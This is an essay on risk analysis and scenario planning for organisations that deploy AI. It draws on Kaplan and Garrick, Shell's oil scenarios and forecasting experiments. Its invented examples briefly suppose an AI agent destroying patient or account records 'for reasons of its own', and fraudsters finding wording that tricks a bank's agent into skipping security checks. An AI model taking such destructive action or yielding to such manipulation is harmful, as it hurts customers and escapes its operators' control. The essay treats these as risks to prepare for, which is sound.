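# Risk Thinking for People Who Build and Deploy AI: Scenario Planning, Intent and Unacceptable Risks

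## What risk thinking asks of an organisation

Risk thinking means describing how a system could fail badly, judging how likely and how severe each failure would be, and deciding in advance what to do about it. Nuclear and aviation engineers have worked this way for decades. Organisations that build or deploy AI systems now have to decide, as those engineers did, how much effort to spend on failures that are unlikely but would be very bad. The work takes staff time and sometimes delays a launch, and most of the failures it describes never happen.

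Specialists have struggled to define even the word "risk". Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define the term. The committee gave up after four years and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it. Published standards still differ. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of methods that AI developers could borrow from other industries, notes that one standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while another defines it as a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

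### Three questions

An older definition is more use to someone with a product to launch, because it amounts to instructions for what to write down. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk is a set of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Each answer has three parts: a scenario $s$ (a described sequence of events leading from the present situation to a possible outcome), its probability $p$, and the damage $x$. The risk is the whole list:

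$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

Kaplan's example of an entry is a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01%, which would cost $100,000, injure two people, cause environmental problems and embarrass the firm. Kaplan also advised analysts to begin by clearly describing the scenario in which everything goes to plan, so that they can recognise failures as departures from it. This is harder for a general-purpose AI system than for a pump, because users decide what the AI system is for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how far older safety methods fit the most capable AI systems, reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse what they build.

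Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat carries great risk, but crossing it in the liner Queen Elizabeth carries little, because the ship is a safeguard. They counted awareness as a safeguard too, because a hole in the road around the corner poses less risk to a driver who knows about it.

Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief based on evidence. The distinction matters for rare disasters. If an event has never happened, there are no occurrences to count, but an analyst can still estimate its probability from the system's design and from experience with similar systems. They thought probability was needed precisely when data were scarce.

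No list of scenarios is complete, so they added an entry, $s_{N+1}$, for everything nobody has thought of. The analyst has to give that entry a probability too.

### Two senses of "intentional"

In discussions of risk, "intentional" can describe either a harm that somebody wants or a risk that somebody with authority has looked at and decided to take.

One of Kaplan and Garrick's anecdotes happens to show the difference between intending harm and choosing a risk. Some people in Los Angeles put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox to harm him. The man was running a serious risk, but he had not chosen it, because he did not know about the snake. By contrast, someone who sets out across the ocean in a rowboat has knowingly chosen a risk, though nobody wants the rower to drown.

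Suppose a company launches a medical chatbot knowing that about 1 answer in 100,000 will give a wrong dose. Any resulting injury is accidental harm, because no person or system was trying to cause it, but the company has knowingly accepted the risk. A competitor launches an identical product and never checks how often it gets doses wrong. Its patients are in the same danger, but only the first company can say who accepted the risk, what estimate that person relied on, and what error rate would reopen the decision. Much of risk thinking consists of finding the risks an organisation runs without noticing and deciding whether to accept or refuse them.

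The two senses can also occur together, as when a company knowingly accepts the risk that a stranger will use its model to commit fraud, a harm the stranger intends. Koessler and Schuett sort catastrophic AI risks by the intention behind the harm into misuse, where humans mean to cause harm, accidents, where they do not, and structural risks, which arise from economic, political and social forces acting together. One of their examples of a source of structural risk is competition that pushes companies to cut corners on safety. The people who cut those corners have usually made a decision about risk without wanting any harm.

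An organisation that confuses the two senses tends to pick the wrong defence. Someone who wants to cause harm will look for a way around each safeguard, so a low accident rate is little evidence that the safeguards will stop them.

### Small chances, many uses

The argument for attending to unlikely, severe failures starts with multiplication. If each use of a product fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses is

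$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on each use, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63%. At 10 million uses a day, the company should expect ten such failures daily, and the chance of a day without any is about 1 in 22,000.

Some real uses are more likely to fail than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a language model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. Many queries that a model almost always refuses still had a small chance of producing the behaviour. The few worst queries often account for much of the risk, and a small test will probably miss them. Developers typically test with hundreds or thousands of queries, but a deployed model can receive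 billions a day.

Jones and colleagues then tried to forecast large-scale risk from small tests by fitting a curve to the ten highest elicitation scores and extending it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is a wide margin, but the forecasts are still more useful than assuming a product is safe because a small test found no failures. The method also assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries, and the misuse experiments simulated people who do not adapt their attempts to the model's answers.

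The choice of model matters too. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) reports error counts by severity for open-weight models, with another AI model as the judge. The best models made about 3,000 errors labelled catastrophic per million queries, and two small models made 53,000 to 63,000. These rates are scaled up from a test of roughly 4,000 queries, so 3,000 per million represents about a dozen observed errors. A test of that size could easily miss a failure that happens once in 50,000 queries.

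The argument so far applies to all failures, including trivial ones, but severity matters because some losses cannot be reversed. A company can refund customers it has charged wrongly, and can reasonably treat a million such errors as a cost of business, but it cannot undo a death or its own collapse. If a firm runs a 1% chance of ruin every year, the risk looks tolerable in any one year, but the chance of surviving fifty years is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. Good years cannot make up for a ruinous one, because the firm does not survive to recover.

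An organisation can learn well by trial and error when failures are frequent, small and visible. But a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year has a 95% chance of not happening in fifty years, whether the organisation's exposure is that low through care or luck. Records from other organisations are of limited help. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, which favour incidents that drew public attention, and that future incidents may not resemble past ones.

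### What a clean test leaves open

A company that has tested its product and seen no failures has evidence that the product is reliable, and it can use standard statistics to work out how strong that evidence is.

Suppose the true failure rate is $p$. The chance of $n$ independent tests all passing is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance equal to 5%:

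$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \ln(1-p) \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses $\ln(1-p)$ being close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and it holds for $n$ above about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations.

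With no failures in 10,000 independent tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At 10 million uses a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the company would need 30 million tests without a failure, which is three days of its traffic.

Three thousand failures a day is the top of the range, and the true rate could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such upper limits can backfire when people use them as estimates in later decisions: "It is better to be candid than conservative". In this example, an analyst who starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible arrives, after 10,000 clean tests, at an average estimate of about 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 failures a day. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that. The test results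 don't show which assumption is right, so the analyst has to draw on what is known about similar products and say so.

The rule also depends on the tests being independent and resembling real use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent tests. Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures by multiplying the number of uses by the measured failure rate, and shows how much the result depends on the definition of failure. One model produced gibberish in 6.10% of its outputs. Another produced essentially none but failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases. Which model is the less reliable product depends on whether gibberish or a missing refusal does more damage, which failure counts don't measure.

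### Ranking a disaster against a nuisance

Once an organisation has its list, it has to choose what to work on. The obvious way is to multiply the expected number of occurrences by the loss from each one and rank the results. Here is an invented example, for a company that sells an AI assistant to clinics:

| Scenario | Expected occurrences a year | Loss each time | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
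| Wrong answer about a bill | 1,000,000 | $20 | $20 million |
| Service down for a day | 2 | $3 million | $6 million |
| Assistant corrupts every clinic's patient records beyond recovery | 0.001 | $5 billion | $5 million |

Ranking risks by probability multiplied by consequence can put the destruction of every patient record last, below a day's outage. Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying the two because it equates a rare catastrophe with a common nuisance, and these are "clearly not the same thing at all". They preferred to say that risk is "probability and consequence".

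Some people therefore want a separate limit for severe outcomes, which applies however the risks are ranked. The clinic company might rule that no scenario costing more than $1 billion may have a yearly chance above 1 in 100,000. The records disaster would then be a hundred times more likely than the limit allows, and the company would have to act on it, however large the billing problem is. Safety-critical industries have limits of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour.

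There is a real case against such limits, and Kaplan and Garrick themselves supply much of it. They held that no risk is acceptable or unacceptable in isolation. A rational person looks at the available options, with the costs, benefits and risks of each, and picks the best mix. Money spent on making one unlikely disaster even less likely might prevent far more harm in road safety or drinking water. A defender of expected loss can add that if $5 billion seems too low for the harm to patients, the remedy is to raise the figure. (Kaplan and Garrick allowed for weighting severe damage more heavily, though they warned that squeezing a risk into one number throws away a great deal of information.)

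The best reply is that some of the numbers are less reliable than others. The company can count billing errors in its logs, but its 1-in-1,000 figure for the records disaster is a judgement, and the analysis behind it may be wrong. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $50 million and the disaster moves from the bottom of the table to the top. Because the ranking depends on its least certain number, there is good reason to keep considering severe scenarios wherever they rank. This uncertainty is a weaker argument for a limit stated as a probability, since checking that limit requires the same number.

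Severity limits also restrict trading one risk against another. Established practice sometimes lets an organisation accept a new risk if it has reduced other risks by at least as much. Under a strict limit, no improvement in billing could make up for the records disaster. Ziosi and colleagues list whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable as an unsolved problem for advanced AI.

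### Endless disasters, scarce attention

The main objection to risk thinking is that people can imagine any number of disasters but have limited working hours. If the clinic company spends an afternoon on an unlikely catastrophe, it has less time for billing errors, which are certain to happen.

Kaplan and Garrick answered a related complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government analysis of nuclear accidents. Critics argued that the list of possible accidents is infinite while any analysis is finite, so nobody should trust the result. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is always incomplete, but replied that any alternative to building reactors needs a risk analysis with the same gap, so the gap alone is no reason to prefer one choice over another. They also thought analysts could handle the entry for unimagined scenarios with ordinary evidence, namely that nothing in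 that category had happened yet.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds. By the rule of three, an industry with 3,000 plant-years of operation and no unlisted accident could put the rate of such accidents below about 1 in 1,000 per plant-year, but two years of sales are too few to give a useful limit for a new product. The "other" entry also stays at zero partly because analysts name each unimagined accident as soon as it happens and move it onto the main list. A fairer measure would be how often past accidents were missing from the lists in use at the time.

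Managers can judge risk thinking by what it changes. This helps them decide when to stop imagining scenarios, which a probability for the unimagined ones does not. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that the purpose of risk analysis is always to inform a decision, and Koessler and Schuett urge AI companies to set up structures that ensure assessments affect decisions. By this standard, a scenario deserves an hour of discussion if some possible conclusion would alter the design, the launch date, the monitoring, or who has the authority to switch the product off. Many scenarios share a response. Being able to withdraw a faulty model within an hour, for example, helps against dozens of causes, including some that nobody has listed. There are therefore far fewer useful preparations than possible disasters, and a team can reasonably stop when new scenarios no longer add to those preparations.

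A lot of paperwork fails the same standard. A document that changes nothing wastes the time spent on it, and it does further harm if it reassures people. Ziosi and colleagues raise this worry about safety cases, which are structured arguments, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. A safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, and relying on one may create a false sense of safety.

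It is hard to judge risk thinking by its effects, because the disasters an organisation prevents leave little trace and are harder to study than the ones that happen.

### Three kinds of surprise

An event can surprise an organisation in three ways, and each points to a different weakness. Take the destroyed patient records again.

- **Not described.** Nobody at the company had thought of it. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms it was still in the "other" entry. The company needed more imagination, or people from outside with different experience.
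- **Dismissed.** An engineer raised the scenario in a review and a manager struck it out as far-fetched. Better brainstorming would not have helped, because the idea was already in the room. The fault lay in how the company judged probabilities, or in who could overrule whom.
- **Not prepared for.** The scenario was in the company's risk register, with a probability and a cost, and a director had signed it off. But nobody had ever tried restoring the records from backup, and when the day came the backup did not work.

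A company that has described a possible disaster, accepted the risk and rehearsed its response may still suffer a terrible loss, but the disaster will not come as a surprise.

Telling the three apart afterwards can be difficult, because everyone involved has a reason to say that nobody could have foreseen the event. The evidence for distinguishing them has to date from before the event: scenario lists, minutes of the meeting where someone dismissed the warning, and records showing whether drills took place.

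## Shell's oil scenarios and how scenario planning works

Scenario planning consists of building several different futures and testing plans against each, without predicting which will occur. Royal Dutch Shell is the best-known company to have described a shock before it happened, and some of the dated documents its planners wrote before the 1973 oil embargo survive. Those documents, and the memories of people who worked on them, support a more modest version of the story than the one business schools and consultants still tell to show that scenario planning works.

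### From nuclear war to the oil market

In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, a friend in the film business, suggested the name "scenarios", according to Art Kleiner's 2003 article *The man who saw the future* in strategy+business. Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold his methods to corporations. By the end of the decade many corporate planners were ready to buy, having come to think that forecasts built on recent economic data could not allow for sudden political and social change, according to *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017).

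Shell had a forecasting system of this kind. From 1965 its Unified Planning Machinery looked six years ahead and assumed, in effect, that existing trends would continue. Two Shell planners went to Kahn for a different approach. Ted Newland worked in London, and Pierre Wack, an economist whom Harvard Business Review (2013) describes as a former magazine editor with a bent for mysticism, worked for Shell's French company. In 1967 both joined a Hudson Institute exercise on the year 2000. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archive, the exercise was meant to test the idea that growth could go on forever.

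Wack learned from the failure of his first attempt at scenarios, in France. He combined two open questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, to get four futures. Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios*, the first of two articles on Shell's experience, that these gave managers only obvious and conflicting strategies. Combining uncertainties that everyone already knew about did not help anyone decide.

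This led Wack to distinguish what is uncertain from what is "predetermined", meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, a planner can say that floods will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later. Wack looked for similar events in the oil market.

### What the planners wrote before the embargo

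Wack joined Newland in London in 1971. Their first set of scenarios covered a wide range of futures, but Shell's top managers found nothing in it to act on. The team then studied the oil-producing countries one at a time and asked what each would want. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so Iran would gain more from raising prices than from pumping faster. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil left in the ground would keep its value better than money in a bank. No country had both plentiful reserves and a pressing need for the income. This meant that some producers would hold back supply while Western and Japanese demand was rising fast.

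In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. The A family described a disruption in supply in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate their price agreement with the oil companies. The B family described no disruption, and was meant to show managers how much they would have to believe to carry on as before. The planners called one B scenario "three miracles". It required huge oil finds in every promising region at once, producers willing to drain their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% for each region. If there had been five such regions, with independent chances, the chance of success in all of them would have been $0.3^5$, or about 1 in 400.

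The embargo came in October 1973, when Arab producers cut supplies over Western support for Israel in the Yom Kippur war. Prices roughly quadrupled. The planners had been right about the direction and the underlying cause, but the date they predicted was two years too late.

On price, the accounts conflict. Kleiner wrote that the planners warned of oil at up to $10 a barrel, against an actual price of $13 by 1975. But Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, went back to the scenario books. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that the highest price in the January 1973 book was $6.15. Shell people do seem to have talked about higher figures than they printed. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, a history drawing on Wack's papers and British government archives, found a May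 1973 report by the government's think tank, which employed several people from Shell, with a "crisis" price of $9. Still, $6.15 is the figure in Shell's own book, and it is less than half of what happened. (It was also a big advance on January 1971, when a Shell forecast could not imagine oil above $2.75 by 1975.)

The best-known image from Shell's scenarios is of the company as a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. Wack placed these "Rapids" scenarios in 1973, before the oil embargo. Jefferson dates the term to a report of October 1974. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, two of whom worked for Shell, give the same date in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005). If they are right, Shell did the thinking before the crisis but gave it its most persuasive label afterwards.

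Like Shell, BP warned the British government of a coming energy crisis, as Turnbull shows. According to Kleiner, everybody in the industry knew that the old arrangement with the Arab producers was about to break down, but nobody was prepared to do anything about it. Two British ministries, however, still expected oil prices to fall.

### How much Shell did about it

Wack's own estimate is the most damaging evidence, and he had good reason to make it higher. After the 1972 presentations, he thought he had won over a large share of the second tier of managers. Within months he found that "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. Managers in the rest were surprised by the embargo because they had not prepared for it, even though Shell had described it to them.

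Wack stopped treating the scenario book as the product and set out to change each manager's mental picture of how the oil market worked. In 1973 the team told the people who ran oil fields that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told the refiners that their industry was about to become slow-growing. It also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, so that managers could estimate how much they would regret preparing too early. Wack believed this round worked. But he added that if any managers still doubted, "the events of October soon made them believers", so it is hard to say how many the scenarios had persuaded.

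*Case study* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) describes how Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refineries, used the scenarios to support a plan he already favoured. Customers could replace heavy fuel oil with coal or gas, but cars had no substitute for petrol. Choufoer therefore proposed building costly equipment to turn heavy products into light ones, which would be very profitable if crude became expensive. Shell (2013) says it gained "billions of dollars" from the 1973 scenarios by selling refineries and other installations or choosing not to replace them.

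Shell's scenario work also led to losses. Its early scenarios pointed to coal and nuclear power as alternatives to oil, and in 1973 the company bought half of Gulf's reactor business. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought out Shell's stake. Jimmy Davidson, who ran the planning department, said the investments in coal and nuclear resulted directly from the planners' work. Any estimate of what scenarios earned for Shell should include the losses from that purchase.

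Historians disagree about how much the scenarios affected Shell. Fosbrook doubted that they had much effect on its operations and saw the story as largely a product of business-school teaching. Turnbull agreed that Wack and his admirers had embellished the story, but found evidence in Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company. Andersson emphasises that Shell also took its scenarios to governments, partly to discourage them from regulating or nationalising oil. Jefferson disputes who deserves the credit. He says that Wack and Newland were incorrigible optimists who ignored colleagues' warnings of a second oil shock in the late 1970s. Jefferson was one of those colleagues, so he has a stake in this too, but the nuclear purchase and the $6.15 figure don't depend on his opinion of Wack.

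### Why Shell's success proves little

Before the crisis, *Forbes* had called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the big oil companies because of its weak finances. Afterwards it was one of the industry's two leaders. The scenarios were not necessarily the cause. The whole industry made very large profits when prices jumped, and Kleiner names Exxon, which did not employ Wack or Newland, as the other leader. Shell had also found the large Brent field in the North Sea in 1971, and by Wack's account it was already more decentralised than its rivals, which would have helped it adjust with or without scenarios.

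We cannot separate these causes by looking at one company with no comparison group. If a third of Shell's decision centres acted on the scenarios and two-thirds did not, someone could have compared how the two groups fared after 1973, but Wack's article does not include this comparison. It would have been imperfect, since the managers who listened may have been better managers anyway, but it would have been better evidence than Shell's rank among oil companies.

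Shell's later successes don't settle whether scenario planning works either, because a team that publishes several contradictory futures every few years will describe many things that later happen. Cornelius and colleagues credit Shell with anticipating the mid-1980s fall in oil prices and the Soviet collapse, but concede that its scenarios underestimated China's rise and global terrorism. The scenarios should be judged by whether they changed anyone's decisions. Jefferson gives a small example from 1981, when he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk Shell's European refiners out of expanding, before oil prices fell. Researchers have since run controlled experiments on scenario planning, which can test cause and effect more directly.

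### The eight stages, worked through for a bank

Consultants and academics turned Shell's practice into a procedure known as "intuitive logics". *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard scenario method. The procedure usually has eight stages. The example below applies them to an invented bank with 1,000 call-centre staff that wants an AI agent to answer customers and make changes to their accounts.

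1. The group agrees on a focal issue and a time horizon. The bank asks how much authority the agent should have, and how many call-centre staff it should keep, up to the end of 2029.
2. Each participant lists driving forces alone, and then the group pools them. The list might include cheap voice cloning, the price of AI models, the law on refunding fraud victims, customers' patience with chatbots, and the chance that the supplier withdraws the model.
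3. The group clusters the forces by cause and effect and names each cluster. Voice cloning, leaked personal data and published tricks for manipulating agents together determine how easily fraudsters can fool the bank's agent. Customers' past experience with chatbots and rivals' decisions to close phone lines together determine whether customers will accept it.
4. For each cluster, the group writes down two extreme but plausible outcomes. By 2029 successful fraud against the agent might be rare or common. Most customers might use the agent willingly, or they might insist on a person.
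5. The group ranks the clusters by impact and by uncertainty and chooses two that are high on both. The two should not drive each other, or some of the futures will make no sense. That criminals will *try* to fool the agent is close to certain, so it goes into every future. Whether they will succeed is uncertain.
6. Crossing the two chosen clusters gives a two-by-two grid of four futures.
7. The group sketches each future, using the leftover clusters to fill in such things as costs, regulation and press coverage.
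8. Small teams write each sketch up as a story, with events in order and reasons for what people do.

The last stage matters because writing a story means explaining how one thing leads to another. Take the future in which customers like the agent and fraudsters can fool it. In 2027 most customers switch to the agent, and the bank cuts its call centre from 1,000 people to 300. In March 2028 a gang finds wording that convinces the agent a caller has passed the security checks, and sells it online. Thousands of accounts lose money over one weekend. On Monday the bank switches the agent off, and the remaining 300 staff have to handle calls that used to need 1,000. Customers who cannot get through start moving their savings elsewhere. An estimate of fraud losses alone would not have included the jammed phones, which result from the staffing cut.

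The bank can now test its plans. Under a full launch, the agent can send money to new recipients from the first day, and the bank cuts 700 jobs at once. Under a staged launch, the agent answers questions and blocks lost cards, but a person approves any payment to a new recipient. The bank keeps its trained staff for the first year, then shrinks the call centre only by not replacing people who leave. The bank extends the agent's powers when hired testers repeatedly fail to fool it, and can switch the agent off within an hour. The figures below are invented gains and losses over three years, in millions of dollars, compared with having no agent.

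| Future | Successful fraud | Customers | Full launch | Staged launch | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet Phones | rare | use the agent | +60 | +40 | 0 |
| Jammed Phones | common | use the agent | −150 | −5 | 0 |
| Idle Agent | rare | want a person | −20 | +5 | 0 |
| Costly Toy | common | want a person | −60 | −5 | 0 |

The staged launch holds up in all four futures, losing $5 million at worst. Having no agent is safer still, so safety alone does not settle the choice. Using Wack's idea of regret, the bank can compare how far each plan might fall short of the best plan for whichever future arrives. The largest shortfall is $150 million for the full launch, $60 million for no agent and $20 million for the staged launch.

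A manager who is confident about Quiet Phones will still prefer the full launch. Let $p$ be the probability of that future and suppose the other three share the rest equally. The full launch then has the higher expected value only if

$$60p - \frac{230}{3}(1-p) > 40p - \frac{5}{3}(1-p) \;\Rightarrow\; p > 0.79$$

Scenario planners usually avoid attaching probabilities to their futures because they worry that everyone will plan for the most likely one and forget the others. A calculation like this keeps most of the benefit of probabilities without anyone having to name a precise one, since the board only has to discuss whether it is 79% sure.

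### What the grid leaves out

The two-by-two grid closely resembles the French exercise that Wack found useless, in which he crossed two obvious uncertainties, got four futures, and learned little. The work became useful when his team went on to study what each oil producer wanted. The bank can study fraudsters in the same way. They want money, so an agent that can send payments will attract far more of their effort than one that can only block cards. How common successful fraud becomes therefore depends partly on the bank's own launch plan. The grid hides this because it treats fraud as outside the bank's control.

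The grid also has little room for unlikely disasters. In stage four, planners look for plausible extremes, and in stage five they discard most of the clusters. An agent that corrupts account records for reasons of its own might never appear in any of the four stories. A list of scenarios with probabilities and consequences, like Kaplan and Garrick's, would at least include it. Scenario planning is better suited to large changes in the world around an organisation. In *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016) explain that planners look beyond past records because similar problems recur, but rarely in exactly the same form, and some events have no precedent.

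### Scenarios about AI itself

People who write about AI have applied scenario planning to the technology as a whole. In 2026, Tim O'Reilly and Mike Loukides of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media used it to compare a future in which AI transforms the economy abruptly with one in which it spreads like earlier technologies. They look for signs of each in the news, and for strategies that make sense in both. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has written a larger set of scenarios for policymakers. They range from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid take-off, and differ in whether countries race each other or cooperate.

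Cabanes and colleagues report that Wack advised against scenarios that vary along a single dimension, because readers pick the middle one and treat it as the forecast. AI scenarios that differ mainly in how far or how fast the technology advances have this weakness. Adding a second dimension, such as who controls the technology, makes it harder to single out a middle scenario.

Either set could save the bank some work at stages two to four, but the bank has to supply the focal issue itself. It has to decide whether its agent may send money to strangers, and a general scenario about how fast AI will improve will not include that question unless somebody at the bank adds it.

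### Why scenarios often fail to reach decisions

Wack's difficulty with two-thirds of Shell is common. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) go further than he did, saying that Shell ignored its first scenarios because a small group of planners in London wrote them without involving enough senior leaders. They also describe newer cases from their own experience. At a large US transport company, a team wrote scenarios about electric trucks but hesitated to show them to top management because they might look like fiction. "We are trained to argue our case with evidence and data," one senior engineer explained. At a city water utility, planners gave their scenarios to operational managers who did not know what to do with them. When someone proposed another round ten years later, few people wanted to take part.

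Part of the trouble can be how scenarios are written. In his second article on Shell, also titled *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalled a futurist who showed him a set of six scenarios and asked for his opinion. Wack called it beautifully written and, when pressed, "impenetrable". Shell's 1972 set also had six scenarios, which Wack later admitted was far too many.

Leaders can also understand a scenario and still reject it. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where in 2006 a planning team presented futures that included commercial spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders thought it unrealistic that private companies would carry people into space, and they replaced the scenarios with their own, which kept the centre in its traditional role. SpaceX has flown NASA astronauts since 2020. The centre did later adopt one idea from the rejected work and began acting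 as a link between NASA and outside partners.

Companies that are required to write scenarios may still not use them. Another study in the same collection examined the climate scenarios of 24 large Australian companies. Most gave little detail about how they had built the scenarios or how the results informed strategy, and many seemed to treat the exercise as a formality. AI companies that write scenarios because a regulator or investor expects them could easily do the same.

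Schoemaker and Phadnis recommend that a company commit firmly to "no regret" moves, which make sense in every future, and make small, staged investments where the best choice depends on which future arrives. For the bank, making sure it can switch the agent off within an hour is a no-regret move, and the staged launch is the small investment. They cite a chemical producer, Alchemy, that tested its Asian supply chain against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014 the projects that suited most of the scenarios had gone ahead smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. They also warn that flexible plans tend to look worse on a standard calculation of value, because that calculation usually assumes a single future. The bank's staged launch has this problem because it earns $20 million less than the full launch in Quiet Phones, the future its managers probably expect.

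They also recommend watching continually for signs of which future is arriving. The US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, had 15 experts review about 100 signals every quarter and pass on the 20 to 30 most relevant for debate. The bank could manage by tracking just how often testers fool the agent and how many customers ask for a person. It would need to write down in advance the level of each at which it would stop the rollout, and which executive would have to stop it.

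Kleiner once ran scenarios for an internet provider at the height of the dot-com boom. Three of the four futures were prosperous. In the fourth, called "Gruel", investors' money dried up. Kleiner tried and failed to get the managers to take it seriously. He wrote that the company might still exist if it had prepared by holding some cash in reserve and spending less.

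## Controlled tests of scenario planning

The largest controlled test of anything like scenario planning ran from September 2011 to April 2012, in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office in Italy before the new year. One team, the Good Judgment Project, also ran an experiment on its own volunteers. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,593 people to no training, about 45 minutes of scenario training or about 45 minutes of probability training. They also randomly assigned each person to work alone, work alone but see other people's forecasts, or join an online team of up to 25. Because the assignment was random, the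 groups should have been about equally good at forecasting to begin with, which allows a comparison that Shell's history does not.

The scenario module taught people to imagine new futures, question their assumptions and consider best and worst cases. It also taught them not to predict too much change or give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), a later paper from the same project, reports that the module closely resembled training that intelligence analysts already received. The probability module taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

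### The Brier score and the results

Forecasters tried to get the lowest possible Brier score, which measures how far their probabilities were from what happened. For each possible outcome $k$, take the forecast probability $f_k$, subtract $o_k$ (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and add up the squares:

$$B = \sum_k (f_k - o_k)^2$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a prime minister will resign and 10% that he will not. If he resigns, the score is $(0.9-1)^2 + (0.1-0)^2 = 0.02$. If he stays, it is $(0.9-0)^2 + (0.1-1)^2 = 1.62$. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, and forecasters do best on average by reporting their true beliefs.

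Mellers and colleagues broke down the first year's scores by when people made their forecasts, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Way of working | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
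| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, probability training worked better than scenario training, which worked better than no training. If the two kinds of training were equally good, a gap this large between them would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The gap between scenario training and no training was clearer.

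The gains were modest, though. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gives 53% to the correct answer scores 0.44, and someone who gives it about 55% scores 0.41. Working in a team improved forecasts made near the end of a question more than either kind of training did. In the last week, untrained people in teams scored 0.22, against 0.31 for untrained people working alone.

The timing is also interesting. Averaged across the three ways of working, scenario training improved scores by about 0.04 in the first week and by less than 0.01 after that, while probability training was still worth about 0.04 in the last week. Imagining alternatives may help most when a question is new and there is little evidence to go on. (In teams, people with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained people in the last week, but a difference of 0.02 in one cell of a table could easily be noise.)

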